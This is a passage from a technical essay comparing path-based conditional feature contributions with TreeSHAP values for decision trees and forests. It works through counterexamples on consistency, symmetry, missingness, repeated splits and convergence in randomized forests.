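The true conditional expectation accounts for the correlation between the symptoms, whichever one is known. Of the 50 patients with a cough, 40 also have a fever, so the average risk among the 50 is 64. The interventional version ignores the correlation and always uses a probability of one half for the unknown symptom.

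The path-dependent version mixes the two approaches. When only Fever is known, it follows the tree to the node for patients with a fever, where the cover reflects that 80% of them cough. When only Cough is known, it averages over the two branches at the root, where the cover is split 50 to 50, even though 80% of the patients who cough have a fever. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem. If the tree tested for cough first, the SHAP values would be 12 for Fever and 36 for Cough, although its predictions would all stay the same.

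CFCs are easiest to compare with the path-dependent version because both use the same node values. In the correlated example, the CFCs are 32 for Fever and 16 for Cough. The path-dependent value function gives the same numbers when Fever comes first, so any difference from the SHAP values comes from averaging in the other ordering. With the interventional value function, Fever gets 8 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, and neither matches its CFC. The difference between CFCs and interventional SHAP values therefore reflects both the averaging and a different rule for unknown features. The baselines can also differ, because the background dataset may have a different average prediction from the training sample.

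CFCs and path-dependent SHAP values also share a weakness, which is that both depend on how the tree arranges its splits. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves this for path-dependent SHAP values with two trees that have the same leaves. Filom and colleagues construct a pair that compute the same function but test two features, X₁ and X₂, in opposite orders. Their first splits reduce the training error by almost the same amount, so a training algorithm could easily produce either tree. For the 27% of cases that fall in one region, their figures give these attributions:

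| Method | X₁ and X₂ when the tree tests X₂ first | X₁ and X₂ when the tree tests X₁ first |
|---|---|---|
| CFC | −0.59 and −0.15 | −0.17 and −0.57 |
| Path-dependent SHAP | −0.49 and −0.25 | −0.29 and −0.45 |
| Interventional SHAP | −0.40 and −0.35 | −0.40 and −0.35 |

Here averaging over orderings roughly halves the effect of the tree's layout, but which feature ranks as more important still depends on the tree. Interventional values depend only on the model's outputs and the background data, so they are the same for both trees.

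However, replacing some of a case's values with another row's can create combinations that never occur in reality, such as a pregnant man, and the attributions then depend on how the model handles them. The background data also need enough rows for a reliable average, but the running time, O(TLR) for R background rows, grows with the number of rows. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 rows in their experiments.

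The true conditional expectation avoids impossible combinations, but it can credit features that the model doesn't use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model that returns its first feature. Suppose both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time. When both are 1, the second feature gets 0.2 of the 0.5 difference between the prediction and the average prediction, because knowing it makes a first value of 1 more likely. Its interventional value is 0, and so is its path-dependent value, because a tree for this model would never test it.

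*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither interventional nor conditional Shapley values are right in general. Interventional values suit questions about how the model uses its inputs, and conditional values suit questions about relationships in the data. The path-dependent version doesn't fully answer either kind of question when features are correlated.

### How close the path-dependent version comes to a conditional expectation

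TreeSHAP, often described as exact, computes the exact Shapley values of its value function, but that function only estimates the conditional expectation. Lundberg and colleagues wrote the two as equal in 2018 but used an approximation sign in 2019. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the same distinction for a range of methods, listing the value function each one proposes next to the one its algorithm approximates.

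Measuring the error requires knowing the data's true distribution, so Aas and colleagues trained XGBoost models on simulated data and compared several methods with the true conditional Shapley values. They expected TreeSHAP to do better than Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose method that in its original form assumes independent features. With three features, TreeSHAP was slightly better in two of the three settings and worse in the third. With ten features from a skewed distribution, the average error was 1.181 for TreeSHAP and 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, compared with 0.199 for the best method that modeled dependence between features.

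Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest on 10,000 simulated cases with five features and a correlation of 0.7 between each pair. On 1,000 new cases, TreeSHAP's relative errors added up to 3.31 over the five features, an average of about 66% per feature. Relative errors can be large when the true value is close to zero. Their own estimator, which counts the training samples compatible with the known features in each leaf, had a total of 0.90. When they varied the correlation from 0 to 0.99, TreeSHAP did well with independent features but became less accurate than their estimator as the correlation rose.

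These are errors only if TreeSHAP is used to estimate conditional Shapley values, not if it is used to describe how a tree's predictions change along its own splits. Amoukou and colleagues' more accurate estimator is also slower, taking 64 seconds to explain 1,000 predictions on a dataset with 12 features, compared with 3.3 seconds for TreeSHAP.

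## Checking whether the path is really one ordering

Lundberg and colleagues described CFCs as following a single ordering of the features, and Loecher and Wu repeated this description. The SHAP documentation describes SHAP's fast approximate mode, which computes CFCs, in the same way. The description is correct for the fever and cough tree, but it can be wrong when a tree splits on the same feature more than once.

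### The published formula and the node values

Lundberg and colleagues define the CFC of feature i as

φᵢ = Σ_j [f_x(A_j ∪ j) − f_x(A_j)]

Here j runs over the nodes on the decision path that split on feature i, A_j is the set of features that the tree splits on above j, and A_j ∪ j is that set plus the feature tested at j. f_x is the path-dependent value function.

This formula always follows a single ordering, in which features become known in the order they first appear on the path. If the tree splits on feature i again further down, A_j already contains i, so that split adds f_x(A_j) − f_x(A_j) = 0. Features not tested on the path can come last, in any order. They add nothing because the tree walk already goes straight to the leaf by then.

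The path algorithm uses node values instead of f_x. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (Sun, 2022) defines the method the same way. Using node values or f_x satisfies local accuracy either way, so adding up the contributions can't reveal a difference between the two definitions.

The formula and the algorithm agree at every split if the value of each node j on the path equals f_x(A_j). When the features in A_j are known, the tree walk follows the case down to j, because every split above j is on one of those features. From j down, the node value averages over all the remaining splits, but the walk averages only over splits on features outside A_j. The two results are guaranteed to match if neither j nor any node below it splits on a feature in A_j.

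This argument assumes that node values are averages of the leaf predictions. Sun prefers to apply XGBoost's leaf formula to internal nodes as well. With a penalty λ above zero, that choice can break the match even in a tree without repeated features.

### A counterexample

The following example is derived from these definitions and is not a published result. Let X1 be uniform between 0 and 1, and let X2 be an independent feature that is Yes or No with equal probability. The tree splits on X1 > 0.5, then on X2 = Yes, then on X1 > 0.75. It predicts 80 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

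For a case with X1 = 0.9 and X2 = Yes, the node values along the path are 10, 20, 40 and 80. X1 gets (20 − 10) + (80 − 40) = 50, and X2 gets 40 − 20 = 20. The value function gives:

- 10 if neither feature is known;
- 40 if only X1 is known, because the case passes both tests on X1 and has an even chance of passing the test on X2;
- 20 if only X2 is known, because a quarter of all cases pass both tests on X1;
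- 80 if both are known.

| Calculation | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| CFC | 50 | 20 |
| X1 first, then X2 | 30 | 40 |
| X2 first, then X1 | 60 | 10 |
| SHAP value | 45 | 25 |
| Published CFC formula | 30 | 40 |

The CFCs don't match either ordering, the SHAP values, or the formula that is supposed to define them. The mismatch begins after the first split, where the node value is 20, the average over all cases with X1 above 0.5. But this case has X1 = 0.9, which also passes the later test at 0.75, so f_x({X1}) is 40. Switching to the interventional value function wouldn't remove the mismatch, because the features are independent and it gives the same four numbers.

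Other cases in the same tree show more of what can happen. Each pair lists X1 and then X2:

| Case | Node values on the path | CFC | X1 first | X2 first | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0.9, X2 = No | 10, 20, 0 | 10, −20 | 30, −40 | 0, −10 | 15, −25 |
| X1 = 0.6, X2 = Yes | 10, 20, 40, 0 | −30, 20 | −10, 0 | −20, 10 | −15, 5 |
| X1 = 0.3, X2 = Yes | 10, 0 | −10, 0 | −10, 0 | −20, 10 | −15, 5 |

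The path for the case with X1 = 0.9 and X2 = No splits on each feature only once, yet the case's CFCs match neither ordering. The tree's second split on X1 is in a branch that this case doesn't take, but it still affects f_x({X1}). Checking only the path for repeated features is therefore not enough to show that the CFCs match an ordering.

For X1 = 0.6 and X2 = Yes, the CFC of X2 is 20, but X2 contributes only 0 or 10 in the actual orderings, so no weighted average of them can produce 20. The case with X1 = 0.3 has the same prediction and the same value function, so its SHAP values are identical, but its CFCs are −10 and 0. The only difference is that the tree sends this case to a leaf at the first split.

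### Repeated splits in ordinary trees

The split at 0.5 in the counterexample is redundant because the output depends only on whether X1 exceeds 0.75 and X2 is Yes. A training algorithm that picks the best split would start at 0.75, and the CFCs would then be 30 and 40, which correspond to a true ordering. Repeated splits on the same feature are harder to avoid when the output changes gradually.

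Suppose the outcome is 80 · X1 · X2, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best first split is at 0.5 on either feature. If the algorithm chooses X1, the best next split for cases with X1 > 0.5 is X2 > 0.5. After that the features tie again, and the path can continue with X1 > 0.75 and then X2 > 0.75.

If the finished tree divides each feature into quarters, the node values on the path to the highest leaf are 20, 30, 45, 52.5 and 61.25. The CFCs are 17.5 for X1 and 23.75 for X2. A single ordering would give 15 to the first feature and 26.25 to the second. The SHAP values are about 20.6 each, so the alternating splits bring the CFCs closer to them than a single ordering would. In the case with X1 = 0.6, the alternating splits leave the CFCs further from the SHAP values, at 15 points away compared with 5 for the ordering that starts with X1.

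In Palczewska and colleagues' iris forest, the path that tests petal length twice also matches neither ordering. The class proportions fit a training sample of seven plants. If that was the sample, then for the plant with a predicted probability of 0, sepal width contributes 0 if it comes after petal length and 1/7 if it comes first, but sepal width's CFC in that tree is 1/4.

Repeated splits on a feature do no harm when they are consecutive. If a path splits on X1 twice in a row, both changes in node value are credited to X1, and the value of the node between them cancels. Only the node values where the path switches from one feature to another affect how the features share the credit.

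Repeated splits on a feature also don't make CFCs differ from SHAP values if the features are independent and the tree's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. A split on X1 then changes only the part of the average that comes from X1, no matter which splits came before. Sun proves a related result for boosted trees. If the training data is unlimited, the features are independent and the target is such a sum, each feature's contributions converge to its own function as the number of trees grows. The differences come from combining repeated splits with interactions, as in the product above.

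### An ordering of splits

CFCs follow a single ordering, but of splits rather than features. If each split counts as a separate yes-or-no feature, the tree never tests the same feature twice on a path, and every node value on the path equals f_x(A_j). The counterexample then has the same numbers as the three-symptom tree from the previous section, with X1 replacing two of the symptoms. Averaging over all orderings of the splits would give X1's two splits a total of about 46.7, compared with a SHAP value of 45 for X1.

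TreeSHAP can combine the tests on X1 because any number of splits on one feature along a path amounts to a single range of values, as Mitchell, Frank and Holmes point out in *GPUTreeShap* (2020). The path algorithm instead narrows the range of X1 in two stages, and X2 becomes known between them.

Weyders (2021), in *Local permutation importances for random forests*, illustrates the difference with a path that tests x2, then x3, then x2 again. To measure the importance of x2, Weyders removes it from both splits at once and compares the new prediction with the original. In the counterexample, removing X1 this way lowers the prediction from 80 to 20. This change of 60 equals X1's contribution when it comes last in the ordering.

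### Deep trees and continuous features

A path can usefully test a continuous feature many times, but a yes-or-no feature only once, because the first test settles its value. Sutera (2021), in *Importance measures derived from random forests*, notes that an ordered feature with n distinct values at a node offers n − 1 splits there. After one split, most of those thresholds are usually still available further down.

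Repeated features become more likely as paths get deeper, and eventually unavoidable. The iris data have four features, so any path with five splits must test one of them twice. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, cite a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13. They add that LightGBM, another boosting library, sets no depth limit by default and often grows deep trees. The no-repeat condition is hardest to meet near the root, because a feature tested there must not reappear in a large subtree. Trees with mostly yes-or-no features, or with thousands of features that each appear rarely, are less likely to violate it.

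An analyst can check a particular case by comparing node values with the value function along its path:

```
known ← empty set
for each node on the decision path, starting at the root:
    compare value(node) with f_x(known)
    add the feature that node tests, if any, to known
```

The root and the leaf always match. If every other node matches too, the CFCs follow a true ordering of the features. A mismatch can be harmless if it lies within a run of splits on one feature, so the next step after finding one is to compare the CFCs with the published formula. The check is slower than computing CFCs because each evaluation of f_x may visit many leaves, but it needs only one evaluation per node on the path.

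### What earlier papers establish

The papers that describe CFCs as a single ordering don't appear to mention this exception. Lundberg and colleagues prove that CFCs converge to SHAP values in an infinite ensemble of fully grown random trees, but only for binary features, which rules out splitting on the same feature twice along a path.

The closest published statements concern mean decrease in impurity (MDI), the usual name for the global gain score in random forests. In *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) prove that MDI scores are Shapley values, assuming an infinite number of random trees, unlimited data and splits that create a separate branch for every value of a categorical feature. After such a split, the same feature can't be used again further down the path. They warn in a footnote that MDI estimates something different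 in trees with two-way splits.

Louppe (2014) had made a similar distinction in *Understanding Random Forests*. With unlimited data, trees with one branch per value match ordinary random forests exactly if the variables are binary, but only approximately if the variables have more than two values.

Sutera and colleagues also define a local version of MDI, which follows the decision path like CFCs but adds up changes in impurity instead of changes in the prediction. They note that these scores generally can't be computed from the value function alone when the training algorithm chooses the best of several candidate features, because the splits on a case's path also depend on other parts of the tree. CFCs show the same kind of dependence in the cases with X1 = 0.3 and X1 = 0.6, which have different contributions even though their value functions are identical.

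### Different cases follow different orderings

Even when every path is a true ordering, the ordering can change from case to case. Suppose a tree first splits patients by clinic, then tests for fever before cough in clinic A and for cough before fever in clinic B. Within each clinic, symptoms and risks are distributed as in the original toy tree.

A patient with both symptoms gets CFCs of 20 for Fever and 40 for Cough at clinic A, and the reverse at clinic B. The clinic feature's CFC is zero in both cases. The SHAP values are 30 for each symptom at either clinic, so the CFCs differ only because the splits are in a different order. A single patient can also get different CFCs from two trees in a forest if the trees test the symptoms in different orders.

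## Testing for consistency and equal credit

In the clinic example, CFCs changed from patient to patient because the order of the splits changed. Retraining a model can also change the order of the splits, and a feature's CFC can then fall even though the new model relies on that feature more. Lundberg and colleagues call this "inconsistency", and it is their main argument against CFCs.

### A stronger effect with a smaller contribution

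Their demonstration compares the fever and cough tree, Model A, with a second toy model, Model B, which adds 10 points to Model A's risk for any patient with a cough. In Model B, patients with both symptoms have a risk of 90, those with only a cough have a risk of 10, and everyone else has a risk of 0. Model B tests for cough first, but the last row of the table redraws it with fever at the root. All numbers in the table are for a patient with both symptoms.

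| Tree | Nothing known | Fever known | Cough known | Both known | CFCs (Fever, Cough) | SHAP values (Fever, Cough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, Fever first | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20, 40 | 30, 30 |
| Model B, Cough first | 25 | 45 | 50 | 90 | 40, 25 | 30, 35 |
| Model B, Fever first | 25 | 45 | 50 | 90 | 20, 45 | 30, 35 |

Cough's marginal contribution is higher in Model B than in Model A, whether Cough becomes known first (25 versus 20) or second (45 versus 40). Its SHAP value is also higher in Model B (35 versus 30), but its CFC is lower (25 versus 40).

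Fever's marginal contributions are 20 and 40 in both models, yet its CFC doubles from 20 to 40. This also violates consistency. If a feature's marginal contributions are the same in two models, consistency doesn't allow its attribution to be lower in either one, so the two attributions must be equal.

These trees never repeat a feature, so each CFC is a marginal contribution from one ordering, but the two models use different orderings. Cough comes after Fever in Model A, where its CFC is 40, and first in Model B, where its CFC is 25. Redrawing Model B with Fever first raises Cough's CFC to 45, above its value in Model A, as consistency requires. The redrawn tree has the same predictions and value function as the original Model B, so changing the layout alone can break consistency.

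Ordinary training would produce the change of order in the example. In Model B, a first split on Cough gives groups with average risks of 50 and 0, while a first split on Fever gives averages of 45 and 5. A training algorithm that picks the best split therefore puts Cough at the root. In this kind of function the root feature gets the smaller contribution, so Cough's added influence moves it up the tree and reduces its credit.

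The example doesn't depend on the two symptoms tying for the first split in Model A. Because of the tie, the algorithm could have started with Cough, and Cough's CFC would then have risen from 20 to 25. But if Model A gave one extra point to every patient with a fever, Fever would be the better first split, and Cough's marginal contributions would still be 20 and 40. The CFCs would be 20.5 for Fever and 40 for Cough. Moving that point from fever to cough would swap the two CFCs, while the SHAP values for Fever and Cough would only change from 30.5 and 30 to 30 and 30.5.

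Sutera and colleagues give a similar example for impurity-based importance scores. In their example, two binary features, X₁ and X₂, predict two outcomes. X₁ carries more information about the first outcome than about the second, whether or not X₂ is known. X₁ scores 0.091 in the best tree for the first outcome, which splits on X₁ at the root. It scores higher, 0.243, in the best tree for the second outcome, which splits on X₂ first.

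### What the uniqueness theorem requires

Suppose an analyst ignored the tree's layout and always revealed the features in alphabetical order. Cough would get 20 in Model A and 25 in Model B, and Fever would get 40 in both. This rule is consistent, although it uses only one ordering.

Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proves that attributions computed along any feature ordering fixed in advance for all models satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy holds because the changes along the ordering add up to the prediction minus the baseline. The other two properties hold because each feature's attribution is its marginal contribution in one context, which is the same for every model. If a feature's marginal contributions are zero in every context, its attribution is zero, and if they all rise or stay equal from one model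 to another, its attribution does too.

Crediting features in a fixed order violates only symmetry. In van Batenburg's example, the value function is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when either one is known and 3 when both are. The two features are interchangeable, but the first in the ordering gets 1 and the second gets 2.

This matters because the best-known argument for SHAP values is a uniqueness theorem, which the literature states in two versions. Sutera and colleagues give the version that H. Peyton Young proved in game theory in 1985: the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies local accuracy, symmetry, missingness and consistency. They add that missingness follows from the other three. In a model whose output never changes, symmetry and local accuracy give every feature zero credit. If a feature's marginal contributions in another model are all zero, they are the same as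 in the constant model, so by consistency the feature also gets zero credit in that other model.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, with a theorem that uses three properties, local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They say that Young's remaining property, symmetry, is redundant for explanations of models, and offer a proof in their supplement. Van Batenburg finds an error in a step of the proof that swaps two features, which is valid only if the method already treats them symmetrically. Lundberg and colleagues repeated the theorem in 2019, and it still appears in the 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey, close to Shapley's original axioms, which include symmetry.

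SHAP values remain the only attributions with all four properties for a given value function, but the correction invalidates an inference about other methods. Lundberg and Lee conclude that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and colleagues apply this to CFCs, which "do not match the SHAP values, and so must violate consistency". The alphabetical rule doesn't match the SHAP values either, yet it is consistent. Young's theorem implies only that a method which satisfies local accuracy and differs from SHAP must fail symmetry or consistency. CFCs do fail both, but the evidence comes from the examples. Model A shows that they fail symmetry, and comparing it with Model B shows that they fail consistency.

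Symmetry also matters for comparing features within one model. In Model B, Cough has larger marginal contributions than Fever, 25 versus 20 when added first and 45 versus 40 when added second. But the CFCs give Fever more, which Lundberg and colleagues present as a further result of inconsistency. The alphabetical rule is consistent, yet it gives the same numbers in Model B, 40 for Fever and 25 for Cough. Ensuring that the feature with the larger effect gets the larger attribution therefore takes both consistency and symmetry.

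Giving up local accuracy also allows other methods, such as the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contributions over all subsets with equal weights. Filom and colleagues note in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that it satisfies symmetry, consistency and missingness. In the three-symptom tree used earlier to explain TreeSHAP, the Banzhaf value gives each symptom 22.5, so 2.5 of the 70 points to be shared remain unassigned.

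### Credit for a feature that changes nothing

Lundberg and colleagues say that CFCs satisfy missingness. This is true of trees that never repeat a feature, since a CFC is then a marginal contribution. It is also true of the formula they published for CFCs. But it can fail for the path algorithm that people actually run. The following example comes from working through the definitions, not from a published source. X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, X2 is an independent feature that is Yes or No with equal probability, and the tree splits on X1 > 0.5 first:

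- if X1 is at most 0.5, it predicts 40 when X2 is Yes and 0 when X2 is No;
- if X1 is above 0.5 and X2 is No, it predicts 80;
- if X1 is above 0.5 and X2 is Yes, it splits on X1 again and predicts 80 above 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

For a case with X1 = 0.9 and X2 = Yes, the value function is 40 with nothing known, 40 with only X2 known, 80 with only X1 known and 80 with both known. Knowing X2 never changes this value, so X2's SHAP value is 0 and X1 gets all 40 points. The node values on the path, however, are 40, 60, 40 and 80, so the CFCs are 60 for X1 and −20 for X2.

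A training algorithm that picked the best first split would split first at 0.75, and X2 would then get no credit for this case. So the example proves that missingness can fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens in trained models. Sutera and colleagues find that their path-based impurity scores satisfy missingness, but they assume that the first split on a feature separates all of its values.

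### How credit depends on depth

The unequal credit in Model A becomes more extreme when the AND function has more features. Suppose a tree tests four independent yes-or-no features, each Yes half the time, and predicts 160 if all four are Yes and 0 otherwise. For a case with four Yes values, the node values from top to bottom are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. The CFCs are therefore 10, 20, 40 and 80, while each SHAP value is 37.5. With ten features, the lowest split would get about half of the total and the root about 0.1%.

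Lundberg and colleagues use multi-way AND functions to argue that CFCs are biased by depth, giving splits near the root much less credit than those near the leaves. They find this especially troubling because training algorithms choose the most useful features first.

The bias doesn't always favor lower splits. Suppose an OR function predicts 80 if either of two features is Yes, and the baseline is 60. When both are Yes, the first split raises the prediction to 80 and the other feature can't change it, so the upper feature gets 20 and the lower one gets 0. The SHAP values are 10 each.

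The AND function also produces unequal credit for cases that fail it. In Model A, a patient with neither symptom gets conditional contributions of −20 for Fever and 0 for Cough, while the SHAP values are −10 each. In the four-way AND, half of all cases fail the first test, and the root feature gets the whole −10 for each of them.

With two features and no repeated splits, there is an exact rule for the difference. Define the interaction between features 1 and 2 as

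I = f_x({1, 2}) − f_x({1}) − f_x({2}) + f_x(∅)

Let I be the joint effect of the two features minus the sum of their separate effects. If the tree tests feature 1 first, feature 1's CFC is its separate effect, f_x({1}) − f_x(∅), and feature 2's CFC is its separate effect plus all of I. Each feature's SHAP value is its separate effect plus half of I. So the upper feature's CFC is its SHAP value minus I/2, and the lower feature's CFC is its SHAP value plus I/2.

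| Function and case | Baseline | Prediction | I | CFCs (upper, lower) | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, both Yes | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20, 40 | 30, 30 |
| AND, both No | 20 | 0 | 20 | −20, 0 | −10, −10 |
| OR, both Yes | 60 | 80 | −20 | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |
| OR, both No | 60 | 0 | −20 | −20, −40 | −30, −30 |
| Exclusive or, one Yes | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0, 40 | 20, 20 |

If I is zero, the two methods agree and the order of the splits doesn't matter. Otherwise, the credit depends on whether the upper split alone determines the outcome. If it does, the upper feature gets all the credit. If it doesn't, the lower feature gets the larger contribution.

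These examples use features that are Yes half the time, which makes the unequal credit easy to see. With unequal frequencies, the root feature of an AND function can have a CFC below its SHAP value but still above the CFCs of the features below it. Suppose fever affects 10% of patients and cough 80%, independently, and the risk is still 80 for patients with both symptoms. The best first split is on Fever, the rarer symptom. The node values for a patient with both are 6.4, 64 and 80, so Fever gets 57.6 and Cough 16. The SHAP values are 64.8 and 8.8. Fever's CFC is 7.2 points lower than its SHAP value, which is half of the interaction, but Fever ranks first with either method.

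### Giving credit to sets of features

Exclusive or is the extreme case because neither feature has an effect on its own, so the whole gap comes from their interaction. CFCs assign all of it to whichever feature the tree tests second. SHAP values split it equally, but they don't show that each feature is useless without the other, because two features that each added 20 points on their own would get the same values.

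The joint contributions from Saabas's 2016 post address this by crediting each change in node value along the same path to the set of all features tested so far. For exclusive or, the first feature gets 0 and the pair gets 40, which describes the function well. In the four-way AND, the first feature gets 10, the first two together get 20, the first three get 40 and all four get 80.

Joint contributions still depend on the order of the splits. In Model B with Cough first, Cough gets 25 and the pair gets 40. With Fever first, Fever gets 20 and the pair gets 45. In each case the pair's share combines the interaction with the separate effect of the feature tested second, so that effect has no entry of its own. The number of entries can also become a problem. Different paths lead to different sets, so a large forest may return many more sets than there are features.

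Lundberg and colleagues separate the two parts with SHAP interaction values, which extend the Shapley formula to pairs of features. Each feature in a pair gets half of the pair's interaction, and what remains of its SHAP value after subtracting these shares is its main effect. For Model B, the main effects are 20 for Fever and 25 for Cough, and the interaction is 20, whichever symptom the tree tests first. For exclusive or, both main effects are zero and the interaction is 40.

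This approach produces a table with one row and one column per feature. The table covers only pairs of features, so it can't show that the four-way AND needs all four at once. The running time is O(TMLD²), which is M times that of ordinary TreeSHAP for a model with M features.

### Two trees that compute the same function

Redrawing Model B changed its CFCs and nothing else. CFCs therefore violate implementation invariance, which Sarpong and Commey list among the standard axioms for attributions and which requires models that compute the same function to get the same attributions. SHAP values satisfy the axiom in Model B, where the two symptoms are independent, but path-dependent SHAP doesn't satisfy it in general.

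The proof is the pair of trees from Filom and colleagues whose attributions appeared in an earlier section. Their model has two features between −1 and 1. It predicts 2.03 if X₂ is negative. If X₂ is positive, it predicts 1 when X₁ is negative and 2 when X₁ is positive. A tree that tests X₂ first needs three leaves, and one that tests X₁ first needs four. The features are strongly related, since X₁ is negative in 97% of the cases with a negative X₂ but in only 41% of those with a positive X₂.

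Consider a case with a negative X₁ and a positive X₂. The baseline is 1.74 and the prediction is 1 in both trees, but the values in between differ:

| Known feature | Value function, tree with X₂ first | Value function, tree with X₁ first |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| X₂ only | 1.59 | 1.40 |

When only X₁ is known, the tree with X₂ at the root averages over all cases, 34% of which have a negative X₂. The tree with X₁ at the root first follows the branch for negative X₁, where 55% of cases have a negative X₂. Averaging over orderings can't remove this difference because both orderings start from these values.

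This is why path-dependent SHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders for the two trees, whether by signed value, as Filom and colleagues rank them, or by absolute value. For cases in the other regions, their figures imply the same ranking from both trees.

Training would produce only the better of the two trees, but Filom and colleagues chose their numbers so that the trees are almost equally good, with first splits that leave a variance of 0.160 in one and 0.158 in the other. They report the same kind of failure for the Eject method.

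The attributions can also disagree in sign. For the pair of trees in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, path-dependent SHAP gives the same feature a positive value in one tree and a negative value in the other.

None of this contradicts the uniqueness theorem, which takes the value function as given. Two trees with different value functions define different games, even if they make identical predictions. Symmetry also depends on the value function. In the earlier example with correlated symptoms, fever and cough had the same role in both the model and the data, but their path-dependent SHAP values were 36 and 12. The value function was not symmetric in the two symptoms, so the theorem didn't require equal credit. The properties of path-dependent SHAP values are therefore weaker than they sound to someone who thinks of the model as a function from inputs to predictions.

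Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP values uses true conditional expectations, which make the attributions independent of the tree's layout. However, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that such values can violate both symmetry and consistency when judged by the model's function. It also gives an example with the model 100x + y and three equally common cases, (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

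When x is 1, changing y from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but y's attribution falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y is 0 only in cases where x is 1, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected output from 67.3 to 100. An analyst who saw only the attributions could easily conclude that increasing y lowers the prediction.

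## Measuring how far the two methods disagree in real models

CFCs can violate consistency and symmetry in a tree with only two splits, but most deployed models have many trees. If some trees test for fever before cough and others test for cough before fever, the differences between CFCs and SHAP values may largely cancel. Lundberg and colleagues prove that they cancel completely in one idealized forest. For ordinary models, the evidence comes from experiments, and the main ones date from 2018 to 2022. Ayad (2025), in a comparison of explanation methods for tree ensembles, still describes their behavior as insufficiently explored.

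### A forest in which the differences cancel

The theorem is about an infinite forest of totally randomized trees, which pick the feature for each split at random without regard to the outcome. All features are binary, and the trees are fully grown, so every path tests every feature. In this forest the average CFCs equal the SHAP values. The proof has four steps:

1. A path can split on a binary feature only once, so a case's path through a tree is an ordering of all M features.
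2. The trees pick features at random, so all M! orderings are equally likely.
3. Once the path has tested the features in a set S, the node holds exactly those training samples that match the case on S. Its value is their average outcome, which is the same in every tree. Each change in node value is therefore a marginal contribution.
4. Averaging over infinitely many trees gives every ordering the same weight, as the Shapley formula requires.

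For Model A, the original fever and cough tree, and a patient with both symptoms, half of the random trees would test for fever first and give Fever 20 points, and the other half would give it 40. The average is 30, which is Fever's SHAP value. A forest of modest size gets close to this value. With T trees, Fever's average CFC varies around 30 with a standard deviation of 10/√T, which is about 3 points for 10 trees and 1 point for 100.

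Lundberg and colleagues don't spell out the third step, but it determines which SHAP values the CFCs converge to. They are the ones based on true conditional expectations in the training data. When features are correlated, path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different values, even in this ideal forest. The following example comes from working through the definitions, not from a published source. It uses the earlier group of 100 patients in which fever and cough are correlated. For a patient with a cough but no fever, the baseline is 32 and the prediction is 0:

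| Calculation | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs in trees that test for fever first | −32 | 0 |
| CFCs in trees that test for cough first | −64 | 32 |
| Average CFCs | −48 | 16 |
| SHAP values from true conditional expectations | −48 | 16 |
| Path-dependent SHAP values, averaged over the same trees | −42 | 10 |

The average CFCs match the conditional SHAP values exactly, and TreeSHAP is off by 6 points. If the symptoms were independent, all three would agree. So when CFCs and TreeSHAP differ in a model with correlated features, the CFCs aren't necessarily wrong. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* describes two trees that compute the same function but get different path-dependent SHAP values, which is another reason not to treat TreeSHAP as the correct answer. The experiments below measure how much the two methods disagree, and only some experiments also test which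 is better.

### How ordinary models depart from the theorem

At each split, an ordinary random forest draws K candidate features at random and uses the best one. Totally randomized trees have K = 1. Suppose a model has ten features that differ clearly in usefulness, and K is 3. The most useful feature is at the root of 30% of the trees, compared with 10% with K = 1. The two least useful features are never at the root, because any three candidates include a better one. Orderings that begin with either of them are therefore missing, however many trees the forest has.

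In the earlier example with a rare fever and a common cough, every tree splits on Fever first if both symptoms are always candidates, so Fever's CFC stays at 57.6 however many trees there are. With K = 1, half of the trees would split on Cough first and give Fever a CFC of 72. Fever's average CFC would then be 64.8, which is its SHAP value.

The proof also doesn't apply when limited depth keeps a path from being a complete ordering of the features. In a model with 50 features, a path with six splits can use at most six of them. Stopping early is harmless if all the samples in a leaf have the same outcome, since further splits wouldn't change the node value. The first step of the proof can also fail with continuous features, because a path can split on the same one repeatedly and may then match no ordering.

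Boosting is further from the theorem's conditions because the trees aren't separate random draws. Each tree is fitted to the errors left by earlier trees, and those errors may keep leading to the same splits. Suppose we boost depth-two trees on the data from Model B, the variant where a cough adds 10 points, and each new tree corrects a tenth of the remaining error. The error keeps the same shape as it shrinks, so every tree splits on Cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the first tree gives Fever 4 points and Cough 2.5, and the second gives 3.6 and 2.25. The totals approach 40 and 25, while the SHAP values approach 30 and 35. Adding more trees here makes the predictions more accurate but leaves the disagreement as large as in a single tree.

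Drawing random rows or features for each boosted tree would vary the order of the splits, though the theorem doesn't cover that case either. Depth matters more, because CFCs and SHAP values can differ only in trees that split on at least two features. If every tree has only one split, they are identical.

### Experiments with randomized trees

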